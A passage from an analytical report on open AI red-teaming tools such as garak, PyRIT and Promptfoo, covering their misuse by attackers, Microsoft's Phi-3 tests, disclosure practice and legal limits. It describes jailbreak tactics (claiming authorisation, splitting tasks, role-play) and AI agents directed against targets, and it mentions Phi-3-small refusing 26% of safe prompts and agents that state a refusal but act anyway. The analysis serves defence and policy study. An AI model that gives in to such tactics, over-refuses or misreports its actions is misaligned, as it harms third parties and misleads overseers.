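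One operator sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, an autonomous penetration-testing agent, and targeted a French auction site. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was watching. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt before it finished. Another operator sent the definitions of HexStrike AI's 150 tools but gave no target, so nothing was attacked. The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions that claimed legal authority for the work and forbade ethical warnings.

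The Strix case seems the most serious, but part of the evidence is ambiguous. Zenity points to instructions telling the agent that it has full authorisation, must take at least 2,000 steps and must keep its name out of its traffic. These appear to be part of Strix's standard prompt, in which case an honest tester would send them too. The operator's unauthorised use of someone else's server to probe a live website is better evidence of bad intent.

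Anthropic described a much larger operation in November 2025. It said a group working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators divided the attack into small tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company. Claude did 80–90% of the work. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools rather than its own malware, and the new part was the software that let Claude direct them. Even this detailed account gives only the types of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, not their names.

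Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran the DeepSeek model through a general-purpose framework called Hermes Agent. The agent looked for targets, found exploit tools and started attacks by itself. According to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from UT Austin's RSOC, a university security centre, the attacker tried more than 460 targets, and the agent broke into none of them without help. The attacker compromised all three confirmed victims manually. Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, because targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable.

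These cases show that attackers try open agent tools, but they provide much less evidence of how much the tools add to what attackers could already do. The auction site suffered no reported damage, and the HexStrike operator may have been setting up a test. In the Unit 42 case, the attacks that succeeded didn't depend on the agent. Anthropic's case involved real break-ins, but a state group could have carried out some of them without AI by using more resources.

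### How much the reports can be trusted

Honeypots record only people who look for exposed servers, so they miss anyone who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot through a paid account. Visitors to a honeypot also have little reason to run a jailbreak scanner against it, because they want its computing power. Zenity identified Codex partly from the labels on its requests, so it could probably have recognised a default garak run, but it mentions none in its accounts. This would be stronger evidence that attackers don't use garak if the honeypots were the kind of system people wanted to jailbreak.

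Suspicious activity is easier to detect than the intent behind it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 "attack sessions" on its own honeypots. Arghire, in *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*, reports that GreyNoise thought security researchers or bug hunters had probably run one campaign, which began in October and tried to make servers contact outside addresses. GreyNoise was more suspicious of a second campaign, which began on 28 December and produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days. That campaign sent harmless questions to more than 70 model endpoints, apparently to find out which would answer, and came from two addresses with a history of exploiting software flaws. GreyNoise's report on both campaigns is nevertheless titled *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, and a reader who saw only the total would count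 the probable researchers as attackers.

Zenity is quicker to assume malice. Its *Proof Over Prediction* describes probes similar to those in GreyNoise's October campaign as attackers mapping their targets, and treats every visit to a honeypot as information about a real attacker. In a separate post on scanning, Zenity Labs concedes that honest researchers often use the same techniques, but lists "the absence of verified intent" among its reasons for suspecting malice. It also notes that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Yet in the Strix post, Zenity Labs argues that the addresses involved deserve more scrutiny because nobody had flagged them. An address's record is weak evidence of malice if being flagged and not being flagged both count as grounds for suspicion.

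All these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. This can affect what they emphasise, though it doesn't make their logs false. In its account for customers, Zenity says that an attacker directed Strix at a live French website but leaves out that the sensors blocked the attempt. It then explains that it turns such findings into detection rules for its product. Anthropic and Google have mixed incentives, since a report of misuse publicises both their vigilance and their models' weaknesses.

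### Which lessons apply to tools that attack models

HexStrike AI attracted criminals even though the programs it runs were already free. This weakens the common defence of open frameworks that their attacks are already public. A convenient interface to existing attacks can be enough to interest attackers, and garak and PyRIT also provide one.

An attacker could hijack an exposed server running an open-weight model and use it to write the prompts for PyRIT's adaptive attacks. The attacker would pay nothing for computing, and the traffic would come from someone else's address. The cost of computing and the risk of losing an account are therefore weaker deterrents than they seem.

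The tools produce different things, though. Strix can give an attacker a way into a company's network, which is worth money immediately. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with requests, and the people in Talos' logs mostly managed that by claiming to have permission. Reports of criminals adopting penetration-testing tools are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many would adopt garak. If developers stop models from accepting such claims, better jailbreaks would be worth some trouble, and attackers who ignore the frameworks today might start to use them.

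Prompt injection is closer to penetration testing because the target belongs to someone else and a successful attack can directly give the attacker private messages or money. None of the reports above describes anyone using a framework's prompt-injection modules against a real application, but serious misuse seems most likely to appear first in those modules.

Talos' logs also give some reason to think that unskilled attackers could repair an abandoned tool. One French-speaking operator, whom Cisco Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used an AI assistant to expand public exploit code into a system for stealing credentials, and had collected data from what appear to be 54 targets. The code was brittle, and some of its features didn't work as advertised. But reconnecting an abandoned copy of garak to a new model is a much smaller job, and an attacker or a small firm with the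 same kind of assistant could probably do it.

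## Records of defenders using the tools

Defenders have less to hide than attackers, but a company that fixes a flaw in its own chatbot usually gains little by describing it publicly. To show that a tool made a system safer, a record would have to document that someone ran the tool, found a weakness and fixed it, and that the fix held against attacks it wasn't designed for. Most of the available figures show at most that someone ran the tool.

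### What stars and downloads count

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. *PyRIT*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites the project's 1,500 stars and 266 forks in July 2024 to support its claim of an active community. By September 2025, the project had 2,851 stars and 552 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Users can star a project without installing it, and the stars remain after development stops. Counterfit, Microsoft's older tool for attacking machine-learning models, still had 842 stars in March 2025, 17 months after the last change to its code.

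Automated systems inflate download counts, but the counts also miss some users. For example, Kaplan and colleagues built a container at Databricks with PyRIT preinstalled, so a team can use the tool there without adding to PyRIT's download count. Even an exact count of users would include attackers, as well as testers who read their results and changed nothing.

The entry for NVIDIA's garak in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI invites users to describe their experience, but it shows no use cases. This is weak evidence, since few companies would think to report there, but it shows that a tool's popularity reveals little about its results.

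### Microsoft's tests of Phi-3

The best-documented defensive use of either tool is Microsoft's work on Phi-3, a family of small language models that it began releasing in April 2024. Anyone can download the models, so Microsoft couldn't withdraw a bad version after release and had good reason to find weaknesses beforehand.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them and used automated benchmarks to choose the best candidates. The AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, then attacked those candidates. Its findings determined what went into the next round of training, and the two teams repeated the cycle several times.

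The red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs and testing candidates. The tests covered 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, phishing and false information about elections. For the text models, the team imagined two kinds of attacker.

| Imagined attacker | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Plain requests for harmful content | Requests over five or eight turns, written by GPT-4 through PyRIT |
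| Intermediate | Encoded requests and public jailbreaks | Gradual escalation, mostly by hand |

PyRIT altered the prompts, sent them in bulk, ran the automated conversations and scored the replies, using separate scoring instructions for each kind of harm. People then checked and corrected the scores, which matters because automated detectors make many errors. According to the discussion in the *PyRIT* paper, the tool's components carried out all the attacks, but the paper's table lists strategies like Crescendo as manual, so people still ran some of the more sophisticated attacks themselves.

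Microsoft tested the models on prompts from the red team before and after several rounds and found that harmful responses fell by an average of 75%. This figure is relative, so a fall from 40% of responses to 10% would count the same as a fall from 4% to 1%. Microsoft also notes that the underlying rates are inflated because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the red team's contribution, let alone PyRIT's. The "before" models had no safety training, so some of the improvement would probably have come from training on public safety data without any red teaming. Later rounds used data made to correct weaknesses the red team had reported, and Microsoft then measured the improvement with the red team's own prompts, which were an easier test than unfamiliar attacks would have been.

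Other results in the same paper are more mixed. On a public test with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts, while Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model, refused 1.5%. But Phi-3-small also refused 66 of the safe prompts (26.4%), while Phi-2 refused only one.

On Microsoft's automated jailbreak test, the three Phi-3 text models gave at least slightly harmful responses in 10.7% to 12.3% of samples, and Google's Gemma 7B did so in 11.4%. Google first released Gemma the day before Microsoft published PyRIT, so a developer could evidently reach a similar score without the public tool.

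The fixes also left gaps. In later manual tests, the red team used a role-playing conversation to get Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the family, to produce hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content. This worked in all four languages tested.

Phi-3 remains good evidence that a team can use a red-teaming framework to find weaknesses, retrain a model and check the result. But Microsoft made the tool, trained the model, ran the tests and wrote the account, and its papers give conflicting counts of its red-teaming operations. *PyRIT* reports that more than 100 operations used the toolkit. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same team carried out "over 80" operations of all kinds between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products. The figure in *PyRIT* probably counts products rather than operations.

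### What publication added

Microsoft's use of PyRIT on Phi-3 supports building such a tool much more strongly than publishing one, because Microsoft didn't need to publish PyRIT to use it. The toolkit began as a set of private scripts and had been public for only two months when the first Phi-3 models appeared. The red team did benefit from material that others had published, since PyRIT's jailbreak templates came from a public website. After PyRIT's release, a partnership with Stanford added two automated attacks from the research literature, but neither is among the tests listed for Phi-3.

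Publishing PyRIT could still have helped Microsoft later. By mid-2024 the team had accepted every outside contribution, and some of the contributed attacks may have exposed weaknesses in other Microsoft products. Organisations that couldn't have built the tool themselves could benefit more, so evidence for openness has to come mainly from them.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* announced a service built on PyRIT for customers of Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The customer selects attacks grouped as easy, moderate or difficult. The service supplies a model trained to write attacks, scores the replies for a fee, and produces a scorecard to help the customer decide whether a system is ready for release.

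Microsoft's Azure service makes PyRIT usable by people who would struggle to configure it themselves. Microsoft could have built the same service on private code, but because PyRIT is open, customers can also inspect the attack code and use the toolkit outside Azure.

Microsoft's own red team also uses more than the published code. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that PyRIT can jailbreak a target automatically using uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Outsiders who install PyRIT have to find their own attacking model, and many well-known models refuse to write attacks. Honest testers and attackers who use the published code therefore have less than Microsoft does, unless they can get a similar model elsewhere.

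### Adoption by other organisations

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, recommends garak to beginners. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, imagines a team that has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model and doesn't know what "jailbroken" means. The security team asks whether anyone has tested the chatbot, and the guide shows how to run a first scan on hardware the team already owns. The imagined team resembles the small firm that garak's makers want to help, though Red Hat isn't disinterested, because it also sells an AI product that it developed with NVIDIA.

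Databricks included PyRIT in its container, and 0DIN built a scanner on garak. Building on a tool takes more commitment than starring its repository, but it doesn't show that anyone's system became safer.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with the OWASP AI Exchange to evaluate whether PyRIT can test AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers chose PyRIT partly because it is open source. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports that the tool works well for the core tasks of sending prompts, running conversations, scoring replies and keeping records.

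The biggest gap is that PyRIT evaluates only what an agent writes. A follow-up article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), gives the example of an agent that announces it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score the announcement but can't tell whether the agent did it. It is more dangerous if an agent writes a refusal and takes the action anyway, because PyRIT alone would count that as a pass. The article advises teams to record the agent's actions separately and compare them with its replies.

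This gap matters most for prompt injection, where the harm usually comes from what an application does with a user's messages or money. An attacker trying to steal money can see whether it arrives, but a tester needs extra monitoring to see whether the agent tried to send it. A small firm may not know how to set that up.

The evaluation also found that PyRIT has a steep learning curve, doesn't produce finished reports and can't natively test several agents working together. It rates PyRIT's support at "95%+" for core red teaming and 40% for checking whole agent systems, but doesn't explain how it arrived at these percentages. Some of its criticisms may be out of date, because it appeared in June 2026 but describes PyRIT in terms of orchestrators, which the maintainers had already replaced. The packaged scenarios in PyRIT's newer scanner may partly address the complaint that the tool offers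 too few ready-made tests.

### Fixes outside the tool makers, and who lacks a red team

These examples show that other organisations find the tools worth recommending, packaging and studying, but none shows an outside organisation using garak or PyRIT to find a flaw and then fixing it. Accenture, the customer that Microsoft quotes in its Azure announcement, said only that it was "looking into" the service. Aracan's chatbot team is imaginary, and the Cloud Security Alliance was assessing a tool rather than repairing a product.

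An independent report of a fix would be much more useful if it named the version of the tool, described the weakness in general terms and gave the results of a second test with different attacks. It would also have to describe how the organisation tested before it used the tool, so that readers could judge whether the fix depended on the tool.

Surveys could help establish how many organisations would not test without these tools. Microsoft's announcement cites a survey by MIT Technology Review Insights, in which 54% of businesses evaluated generative AI by hand and 26% had started to use automated methods or used them consistently. Evaluation includes checking whether answers are accurate and useful, so a company can evaluate its system without attacking it, and the survey doesn't measure how many companies lack a red team.

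Windows Central's *Microsoft open-sources tool that helps secure AI and machine learning* reported in 2021 that a Microsoft survey had already found many organisations without the right tools to secure their AI systems. Microsoft had a reason to publicise both surveys, since it was launching a testing tool each time. The surveys make it plausible that free tools reach organisations with nothing comparable, but they don't measure how many of those organisations use the tools.

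### Microsoft's lessons and the charge of security theatre

Microsoft's experience gives reasons to expect less from automation than the Phi-3 figure suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped the team find important weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of harm, but they warn against using it to remove people from the work. Models can score replies for obvious harms such as hate speech, but they are less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has needed specialists.

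They also found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and that the best results came from combining several weaknesses across an application. In one operation, the testers used manually written prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions, then got it to write and run a program that extracted private data. A tool that sends thousands of prompts to a model may miss this kind of attack, because each step depends on what the tester has learned about the rest of the system.

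Only one of the paper's five detailed case studies ends with a completed fix, and that flaw was in conventional software. A video application used an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal resources through a specially made file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't credit PyRIT with the discovery. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and its product teams are responsible for repairs, which may explain the lack of other fixes. Still, the paper gives much better evidence of finding weaknesses than of removing them.

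Bullwinkel and colleagues also doubt that AI systems can ever be made completely secure. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such prompts harder to find but can't rule them out. They therefore recommend raising the cost of an attack, ideally above what the attacker would gain from it. By that standard, a fix can be worthwhile even if someone later gets past it, but a low attack success rate today doesn't guarantee safety.

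The harshest criticism of red teaming itself comes from Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies and governments offer it as an answer to almost every worry about AI without agreeing on what it involves. They write that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but object that the public can't tell whether they do.

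Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, covering systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Anthropic's Claude. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, leaving harder risks unexplored. The researchers relied on public accounts, so they may have missed better work that companies kept private. They published before PyRIT's release, so they don't assess it.

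They do offer a list of questions for judging an exercise, and it can be applied to Phi-3.

| Question | Answer for Phi-3 |
|---|---|
| What threats did the exercise cover? | Low-skilled and intermediate attackers seeking harmful content |
| Which automated tools did the testers use? | PyRIT, with human checks on its scores |
| Who was responsible for fixing the problems? | Microsoft's safety training team |
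| How did anyone check the fixes? | The red team's prompts, before and after, and separate benchmarks |
| Who held the developers to account? | An independent team, but inside Microsoft |

The red-teaming of Phi-3 was more than security theatre, because its findings changed the training and Microsoft measured the outcome. However, the red team didn't imagine highly skilled attackers, and nobody outside checked the work. Publication helps with the lack of an outside check, because anyone can download PyRIT and Phi-3 and run similar attacks, whereas an outsider can't repeat a test that used private software on a private model.

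However, an easy tool also makes it easier to test only for show. A company could run the simplest attacks once, show customers a good score and skip the harder attacks. Azure's scorecard and garak's summary page are useful to a team that intends to fix the problems they reveal, but a company could also use either one just to look safe. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) focuses more on the shortage of good tools. It argues that open AI red-teaming tools lag behind the mature, well-maintained ones in conventional security, and urges AI red teams to share the software they develop. Better tools can make serious testing easier, but a company still has to choose to do it.

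### What happened when Counterfit lapsed

Microsoft's Counterfit gives some indication of what defenders lose when maintenance stops. Microsoft released it as open source in 2021 to automate attacks on older kinds of machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers and credit-card fraud detectors. Microsoft's red team used it regularly. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed on 4 October 2023. By March 2025 the project had 24 open issues, and Microsoft had not archived it on GitHub to mark it as inactive.

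Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT four months after the last change to Counterfit, writing that Counterfit was still valuable for traditional systems but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI. Counterfit lacked attacks suited to chatbots and other generative models. The company's red team moved to PyRIT, but PyRIT is designed for generative models, so someone testing a fraud detector couldn't simply switch to it.

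Counterfit contained few attacks of its own and mostly provided a common interface to existing attack libraries. Its users could work directly with one of these libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which was still getting new releases in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The attacks therefore remained available to attackers and defenders without Counterfit, but defenders lost the simpler interface. It is unclear how many of Counterfit's users switched to the toolbox, gave up testing or stayed with the old version.

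The installation process was probably the first part of Microsoft's *Counterfit* to become outdated. The instructions on the project's home page set up Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024. An old copy can still run in an old environment, but with components that no longer get security fixes. The page also lists Windows and macOS support as a work in progress, with updates to come.

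That page has no notice that development has stopped. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on security testing for AI, lists Counterfit among the available tools. The OECD catalogue that includes garak also has an entry titled *Counterfit*, which describes the tool as a flexible platform for finding weaknesses before deployment. A small firm that found Counterfit through the catalogue would have to check the dates of the code changes to learn that nobody was maintaining it.

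## How tool makers limit misuse

Tool makers have options between publishing everything and letting a tool lapse, as Microsoft did with Counterfit. They can delay the release of some attacks, leave out the most harmful material, set rules for contributors and users, or keep part of the software on their own servers. Code-hosting sites and criminal law impose further limits. Most of these measures also hinder honest testers.

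### Selling early access to attacks

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, runs a bug bounty for new ways of attacking AI models and packages some of the findings as probes for its scanner, which is built on garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced the scanner's release under the Apache licence with 179 community probes and six from the bug bounty. A paid Enterprise edition, which 0DIN manages for the customer, adds nearly 500 bounty probes that 0DIN has not yet made public. If the two sets don't overlap, a little over a quarter of the probes are public.

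This is staged release, which lets a paying customer test its chatbot against a new attack and block it before most attackers hear of it. The closest evidence from conventional security, on markets for software flaws, weakly favours such a head start. Staged release also keeps the newest attacks from beginners who only download the free scanner. It does not stop the person who discovered an attack from sharing it, and Mozilla's announcement mentions no check on who the Enterprise customers are. Even Fortra, which vetted the buyers of Cobalt Strike, couldn't keep the product from criminals.

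The risk of a leak during staged release also grows with the number of customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each customer has a 0.5% chance of leaking a given attack before its publication. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 10% with 20 customers and about 63% with 200. Staged release therefore works best at keeping attacks secret when most defenders don't get early access.

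Those defenders include the small firms that garak's makers wanted to help, along with university researchers and volunteers who work on open-weight models. Mozilla offers companies a free assessment that reports their attack success rate and compares it with that of the leading models. This helps firms that have never tested anything, but it doesn't replace a test they can repeat after each change.

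Mozilla says it favours openness because locking its tools away would make 0DIN only "marginally stronger" and the wider internet weaker. The same reasoning would seem to apply to the 500 probes it sells. The bounties do need funding, and without them many of these probes might not exist. But a company that sells advance notice has more to sell the longer an attack stays private. Mozilla promises to add probes to the free scanner as 0DIN discloses more attacks, but it sets no deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix before it publishes. A similar deadline for each probe would let 0DIN keep its paying customers and limit how long everyone else has to wait.

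### Publishing results without the attacks

Researchers can also describe an attack without releasing the material needed to run it. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) present a red-teaming framework, which they tested on six leading models. They promise not to release full transcripts in which a model gives a complete harmful answer, or to distribute individual attack texts separately from the software that organises them. Their records of conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons stay under access control. Dreadnode, by contrast, published harmful replies from Llama Scout without first coordinating with Meta.

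Shen, Toyoda and Leung did not coordinate disclosure of their main results either, but they explain that they regard the work as measuring a known weakness. Their framework combines techniques that others had already published, and they report only overall results. They will share details with the affected companies on request. In some earlier work, they found specific flaws in services that people were using, so they told the providers and confirmed the fixes before publishing.

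This is a sensible approach to coordinated disclosure for a method that works on models from several companies. A researcher who finds a specific flaw that a company can fix tells that company and waits, but waiting achieves little when the weakness is general and already public. The promise to share details on request is less convincing. Contacting the developers of only six models would have taken a few emails, and the developers could have trained against the transcripts.

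Withholding transcripts stops people from copying a prompt or a harmful answer out of a paper. It does much less to stop someone who can install a program, and Shen, Toyoda and Leung link to a public reference implementation of their framework. The promise about attack texts covers only texts taken out of the framework, so publishing them as part of the software would not break that promise. Whether the policy reduces misuse therefore depends mostly on what the public code contains.

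When researchers withhold their transcripts, defenders have to trust the scoring, even though automated judges make mistakes. Sharing the transcripts with a few outside researchers under an agreement would let them check the results without putting the harmful answers online.

### What garak and PyRIT accept

Maintainers of an open framework can limit misuse more simply by rejecting dangerous attack modules. Both projects have rules for accepting contributions, but the rules serve other purposes.

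garak's *Writing a Probe* sets three conditions. A new probe must be novel, meaning it differs enough from the existing ones. It must be demonstrated, which means that an article or experiment shows it getting something out of a model that wasn't available without it. And it must be substantial, with about 30 prompts as a reasonable minimum, because a score based on one or two prompts means little. The maintainers explain that every probe takes time to review and costs users money to run. They don't mention misuse.

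The second condition is close to a test of marginal uplift, except that uplift counts in a module's favour, so the condition excludes weak attacks but not powerful new ones. That is reasonable for a testing tool, since a tester learns nothing from a probe that never succeeds. But it means the existing rules would admit the modules that critics worry about most.

Other requirements concern quality and ownership. garak's maintainers describe it as a toolkit for security, not content safety or bias, so they might turn away a collection of prompts that only produces offensive text. Its contributors must sign off each change with a name and write tests for new components. For PyRIT, Microsoft's *Contributing* says that only members of the company's AI Red Team can merge a change, after checking the tests and documentation. Most contributors also sign an agreement confirming that Microsoft may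 use their work. Neither guide requires contributors to say whether they have told the affected developer about the attack, or who else might use it.

Adding such a question to the review would not be enough, because review happens in public. Contributors to garak submit finished code to the public repository. According to garak's FAQ, people who only want to suggest an attack should open a GitHub issue with example prompts. The maintainers can refuse to package an attack, but by then anyone may have read it. To delay or withhold it, they would need a private submission channel, like those many software projects have for reporting security flaws. That would slow the work down and might put off newcomers, who supplied most of the new attack material in PyRIT 0.9.0.

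garak does have one feature that could limit misuse inside the software. In a newer type of probe, the technique is separate from the goal, and the user chooses which goals to test. The author of the probe can list goals that the technique should never be used for. A maintainer could use this list to keep a strong technique away from, say, questions about weapons. garak's guide doesn't give misuse as the reason for the feature, though, and anyone can delete the list from their own copy. The same design also lets one technique serve many goals without any new code, so it may help a misuser more than the list hinders one.

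Rules for users are weaker still. NVIDIA's introduction to garak includes no instruction to attack only systems the user has permission to test. The Apache and MIT licences disclaim liability for the software but allow its use for any purpose. Most of the industry follows the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and the Initiative doesn't accept licences that exclude a field of use, so a licence that forbade misuse could fall outside the definition. A notice about permission would be compatible with either licence and wouldn't hinder honest testers. It would stop very few attackers, but it would warn beginners who don't realise that testing someone else's chatbot can get them into trouble.

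### Permission from the company that runs the model

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that model providers' usage policies generally prohibit attempts to draw out undesirable content, even when the content is legal. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the provider can close the account or take legal action. A researcher may therefore break the terms simply by running garak against a commercial model.

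OpenRouter gives customers access to models from many companies through one account. According to its *Red Teaming*, customers need approval before they try jailbreaks or prompt injection, because most providers' terms don't support such testing. Applicants have to describe their purpose, the models, the types of attack and the timetable. Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter can refuse. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole platform.

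An attacker won't apply for approval and can open another account after a ban. But some providers check prompts automatically as they arrive, even for customers who have arranged for nothing to be stored. When those checks flag a prompt, approval helps OpenRouter tell honest tests from attacks. This approach has an advantage over any restriction on the tools because it works the same way whether the prompts came from garak, PyRIT or a forum.

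The burden of getting approval falls on people who follow the rules. Five days is a short wait for a research project, but a firm that wants to scan its chatbot before every update needs a standing approval. Independent researchers also worry that the company granting permission may not welcome what they find. One proposed remedy is the safe harbour in the 2024 paper's title, under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. Maintainers can't grant that protection themselves.

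### Promptfoo and attacks that stay on a server

Promptfoo is an open tool for testing AI applications, but its maker keeps some of the attacks on its own servers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company behind the tool. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 were active each month. They promised to maintain the open version and to keep supporting models from many companies. Promptfoo's repository now describes it as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence. In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to users of Evals, an OpenAI product that is being closed down.

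Promptfoo's open licence covers less of the tool than a new user might expect. The company's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes which parts need its servers.

| Part of a test | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Sending attacks to the system under test | The user's machine |
| Writing ordinary tests and scoring replies | Promptfoo's servers by default, or a model the user supplies |
| Tests for harmful content and indirect prompt injection, and several jailbreak methods | Promptfoo's servers only, except in a paid version that customers install themselves |

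With the default settings, Promptfoo's servers receive a description of the application, the prompts, the replies, the scoring criteria and the user's email address. They also record users' consent to the harmful-content tests. The company could therefore notice an account that requests only the most dangerous tests and cut it off. Promptfoo's guide doesn't explain what, if anything, would lead the company to refuse someone.

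Promptfoo limits how many requests users can send to a target. According to its *Configuring Inference*, requests count toward the limit even if users supply their own models, and the stated purpose is fair access rather than safety. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a guide from the comparison site Agent Security Index, puts the free allowance at 10,000 requests a month. A default garak run makes about 79,000 requests, so a scan of that size would take nearly eight months at that rate, but someone who wants a single forbidden answer could stay well within the limit.

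Hosting prevents the piracy that Fortra couldn't stop, since attackers can't copy attack code that never leaves the server. It also makes a fork less useful, because Promptfoo's open code doesn't include its harmful-content tests. But defenders would lose those tests too if OpenAI closed the servers. The founders' promise to continue the open project is encouraging, but only the MIT licence is binding, and it doesn't guarantee a hosted service.

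An attacker can get around the monitoring by giving a false description and a new email address, or by using garak or PyRIT instead. Restricting a hosted tool reduces misuse only if its attacks are better than the ones people can download, and nobody seems to have compared them.

Honest users give up some privacy. Promptfoo advertises on its project page that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine. A reader could easily assume this includes red teaming, but by default red teaming doesn't run entirely on that machine. A hospital that can't send its chatbot's replies to another company would have to either supply its own models and do without the harmful-content tests, or buy the version it can install itself.

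OpenAI also competes with companies whose models Promptfoo tests. Promptfoo's servers receive the target's replies when they do the scoring, so a rival's customers may hesitate to use them. Microsoft and NVIDIA have commercial interests in AI models too, but their tools, PyRIT and garak, don't need to send results back to them. The same concern may soon apply to more of these tools. Agent Security Index reports that the security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode.

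OpenAI sells a separate red-teaming service to large customers under stricter terms. *Red teaming* requires them to submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission to look for flaws in open-source or other outside code, a rule that would stop an honest researcher as well as a criminal. OpenAI can enforce these conditions because it controls the accounts. For open-source red teaming, the page directs readers to Promptfoo, a free tool whose MIT licence imposes no such conditions.

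### GitHub's policy on exploit code

Both garak and PyRIT are hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In March 2021, criminals and state-backed groups were breaking into organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server. About a week after Microsoft released patches at the start of that month, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, which removed it within hours.

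Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, was appalled that Microsoft had taken down a researcher's code for attacking a Microsoft product when the patch was already out. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, replied that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and that publishing a complete attack was reckless. Kennedy considered the flaw fixed once the patch was released, while Hutchins thought people had to install it first. The same disagreement applies to jailbreaks for open-weight models, whose users may never install the safer version.

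After asking for comments, GitHub published a new policy in June 2021 that explicitly allows dual-use security research, including exploit code. GitHub assumes that most such projects are shared with good intentions. The policy forbids using GitHub to support an active attack, for example as the server from which malware downloads its next component. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub can restrict a dual-use project to disrupt an ongoing attack. It prefers to put the code behind a login and treats removal as a last resort. The policy also encourages owners to describe potentially harmful content in a notice and provide a security contact, and it allows appeals.

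These rules hinder defenders very little, because GitHub steps in only during an attack. They also stop very little misuse of AI, because the policy covers technical harm such as lost data or a service outage, and a chatbot that writes a fraudulent letter causes neither. A prompt-injection module might fall under the rule if attackers were downloading it from GitHub during a campaign to damage companies' data, but an ordinary jailbreak collection almost certainly wouldn't.

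In 2024, GitHub added a rule that is more directly relevant to some jailbreaks. It bars projects that are designed for, or encourage, making sexual images of real people without their consent. The rule could apply to software like the Storm-2139 group's, but not to a general framework that someone else misuses for the same purpose.

### Laws on supplying tools for crime

British and German law both make it a crime to supply some hacking tools, but each has a test meant to protect people who supply tools for honest work.

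| | UK: Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Germany: Criminal Code, section 202c |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2008 | 2007 |
| What it covers | Any article, including a program or data in electronic form | Passwords and access codes, and programs whose purpose is a listed offence |
| What the supplier must have in mind | Intends criminal use, or believes it is likely | Intends to prepare an offence |
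| Longest prison sentence | Two years | Two years |

The British test caused alarm because a supplier can be guilty without wanting any crime to happen, and anyone who publishes a popular security tool knows that somebody will probably misuse it. Guidance in England and Wales reduces the risk of prosecution by telling prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the tool mainly for crime, whether it is available through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. garak and PyRIT do well on all of these factors, while a criminal's paid hacking service built on jailbroken models does badly.

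In Germany the test concerns the program as well as the person. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2009 that the section doesn't cover a program merely because criminals could use it. Somebody must have written or altered the program to commit such an offence, and that purpose must be visible, for example in how the program works or how the seller advertises it. An ordinary dual-use tool therefore isn't covered.

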